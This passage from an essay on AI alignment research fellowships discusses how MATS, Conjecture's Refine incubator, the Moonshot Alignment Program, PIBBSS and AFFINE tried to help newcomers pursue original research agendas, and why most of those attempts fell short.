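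Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged. This is the most useful of the safeguards for a fellow who already has an idea, because they can pursue it without leaving the program. But another mentor has to like the idea and have time, and the fellow has to be willing to tell the first mentor. That may be awkward in a small field, where the first mentor could later review their work or interview them for a job.

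Finally, MATS tried to mix fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups, though fellows usually shared an office with their own stream. Its seminars included speakers who disagreed with one another. Fellows spent far more time with their peers than with their mentors. This is the safeguard most likely to bring out projects that juniors would never have proposed, because a fellow risks little by mentioning a strange idea to a roommate who has no say over their funding. The idea still has to reach somebody senior to be funded.

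None of these measures helps applicants whom every mentor turned down, or people who saw the list of mentors and didn't apply. The post mentions that some fellows changed mentors but doesn't give a number, and it doesn't compare fellows who had the safeguards with fellows who didn't. A fellow from a later cohort credited her stream with teaching her to form her own opinions about alignment. She may well be right, but her testimonial comes from a page for prospective fellows.

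### Refine, an incubator for new agendas

Adam Shimi of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried a more radical solution in 2022. He thought that existing programs mostly trained people to work on established researchers' ideas, and that newcomers with their own ideas had nowhere to go. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* lists a lack of feedback as one of newcomers' main problems, since even established researchers got little on the field's main forum and a newcomer usually knew nobody to ask.

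Shimi's program, Refine, offered four or five people three months in London with housing, travel, a desk and about $3,000 a month after tax. They would spend the first month studying the alignment problem and the assumptions behind existing approaches. They would spend the next two coming up with ideas, testing them and discarding the bad ones, until each had a project worth another six months of funding. Fellows didn't have to work on Conjecture's agenda, and Shimi said he wanted ideas he wouldn't have thought of himself. He looked for people who would keep trying new approaches to a question, and he warned that knowing the field well could make it harder to think of anything new.

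In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi judged the program by his original aim of producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. None of the five participants met it. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before doing alignment research.

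He blamed the recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, an online movement focused on clear reasoning, so the applicants resembled one another and the people already in the field. Advertising there was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought that each participant was weak in at least one ability that independent research requires, such as generating ideas or coping with the insecurity.

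Although Shimi wanted nobody to follow him, much of the program's discussion was about two of his own theoretical ideas, with feedback on the participants' ideas alongside. This probably happens easily when one person runs the sessions, because that person teaches what they know. Shimi later thought he should have started with a broad survey of the field and exercises in finding holes in existing theories.

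Shimi said he wasn't running another cohort because doing it properly would take more effort, MATS was growing and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it left the hard question of what to do about alignment to somebody else, and he now had a plan for tackling it himself.

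The result is weak evidence against the idea of such a program. If each participant had a 10 percent chance of developing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59 percent of the time. Even with a 30 percent chance each, they would all fail 17 percent of the time. Shimi wrote his assessment only weeks after the program ended, which barely left time for a new agenda to take shape. Another researcher later called his standard harsh, because even a perfect program would probably produce mostly variations on existing approaches.

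Refine did have other benefits. The participants published around 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the program. Several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply. But the program protected them for only three months and gave them some help looking for grants. Anyone who left with a strange idea would have needed a sponsor just as the program ended.

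### Later attempts

The Moonshot Alignment Program, a more recent project, invited people to spend up to five weeks on what its organizer considered the hard part of alignment. According to *lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, 298 people signed up and about 15 took part.

The organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and expected to share the work with technically stronger colleagues. But the work also required good communication, a sense of what alignment research needs and several free hours a day, and nobody else had all of these. A colleague's software for ranking the applications took days to fix and was slower than ranking them by hand. The reading guides for each topic also took much longer than expected, because the team had to learn a lot of mathematics to write them. The program started two weeks late, and most people who had signed up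 never took part.

These failures are almost no evidence about whether outsiders can find new approaches, since so few of them got the chance to try. They do show how much time it takes to consider unfamiliar ideas seriously. A mentor with an established agenda can quickly see whether an applicant fits it, but someone open to any agenda has to understand each proposal. At half an hour each, 298 applications would take about 150 hours. Next time, the organizer plans to promise feedback to only 50 applicants and to start preparing at least three months ahead.

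PIBBSS, a fellowship that recruits from fields outside alignment, addresses the problem of similar applicants more directly. Shimi thought it had brought together a more varied group than Refine, though it still struggled to attract people from the most distant fields, such as the social sciences. AFFINE, an intensive retreat on the deep difficulties of alignment, tried having participants teach one another. *affine a retrospective* describes mentors available for individual conversations and arguments that started when someone walked past a whiteboard. Peer teaching needs fewer senior researchers, but it faces the objection MATS's commenter raised, that beginners may pass on each other's mistakes. A program could have peers develop a strange idea and bring in a senior researcher later to criticize it.
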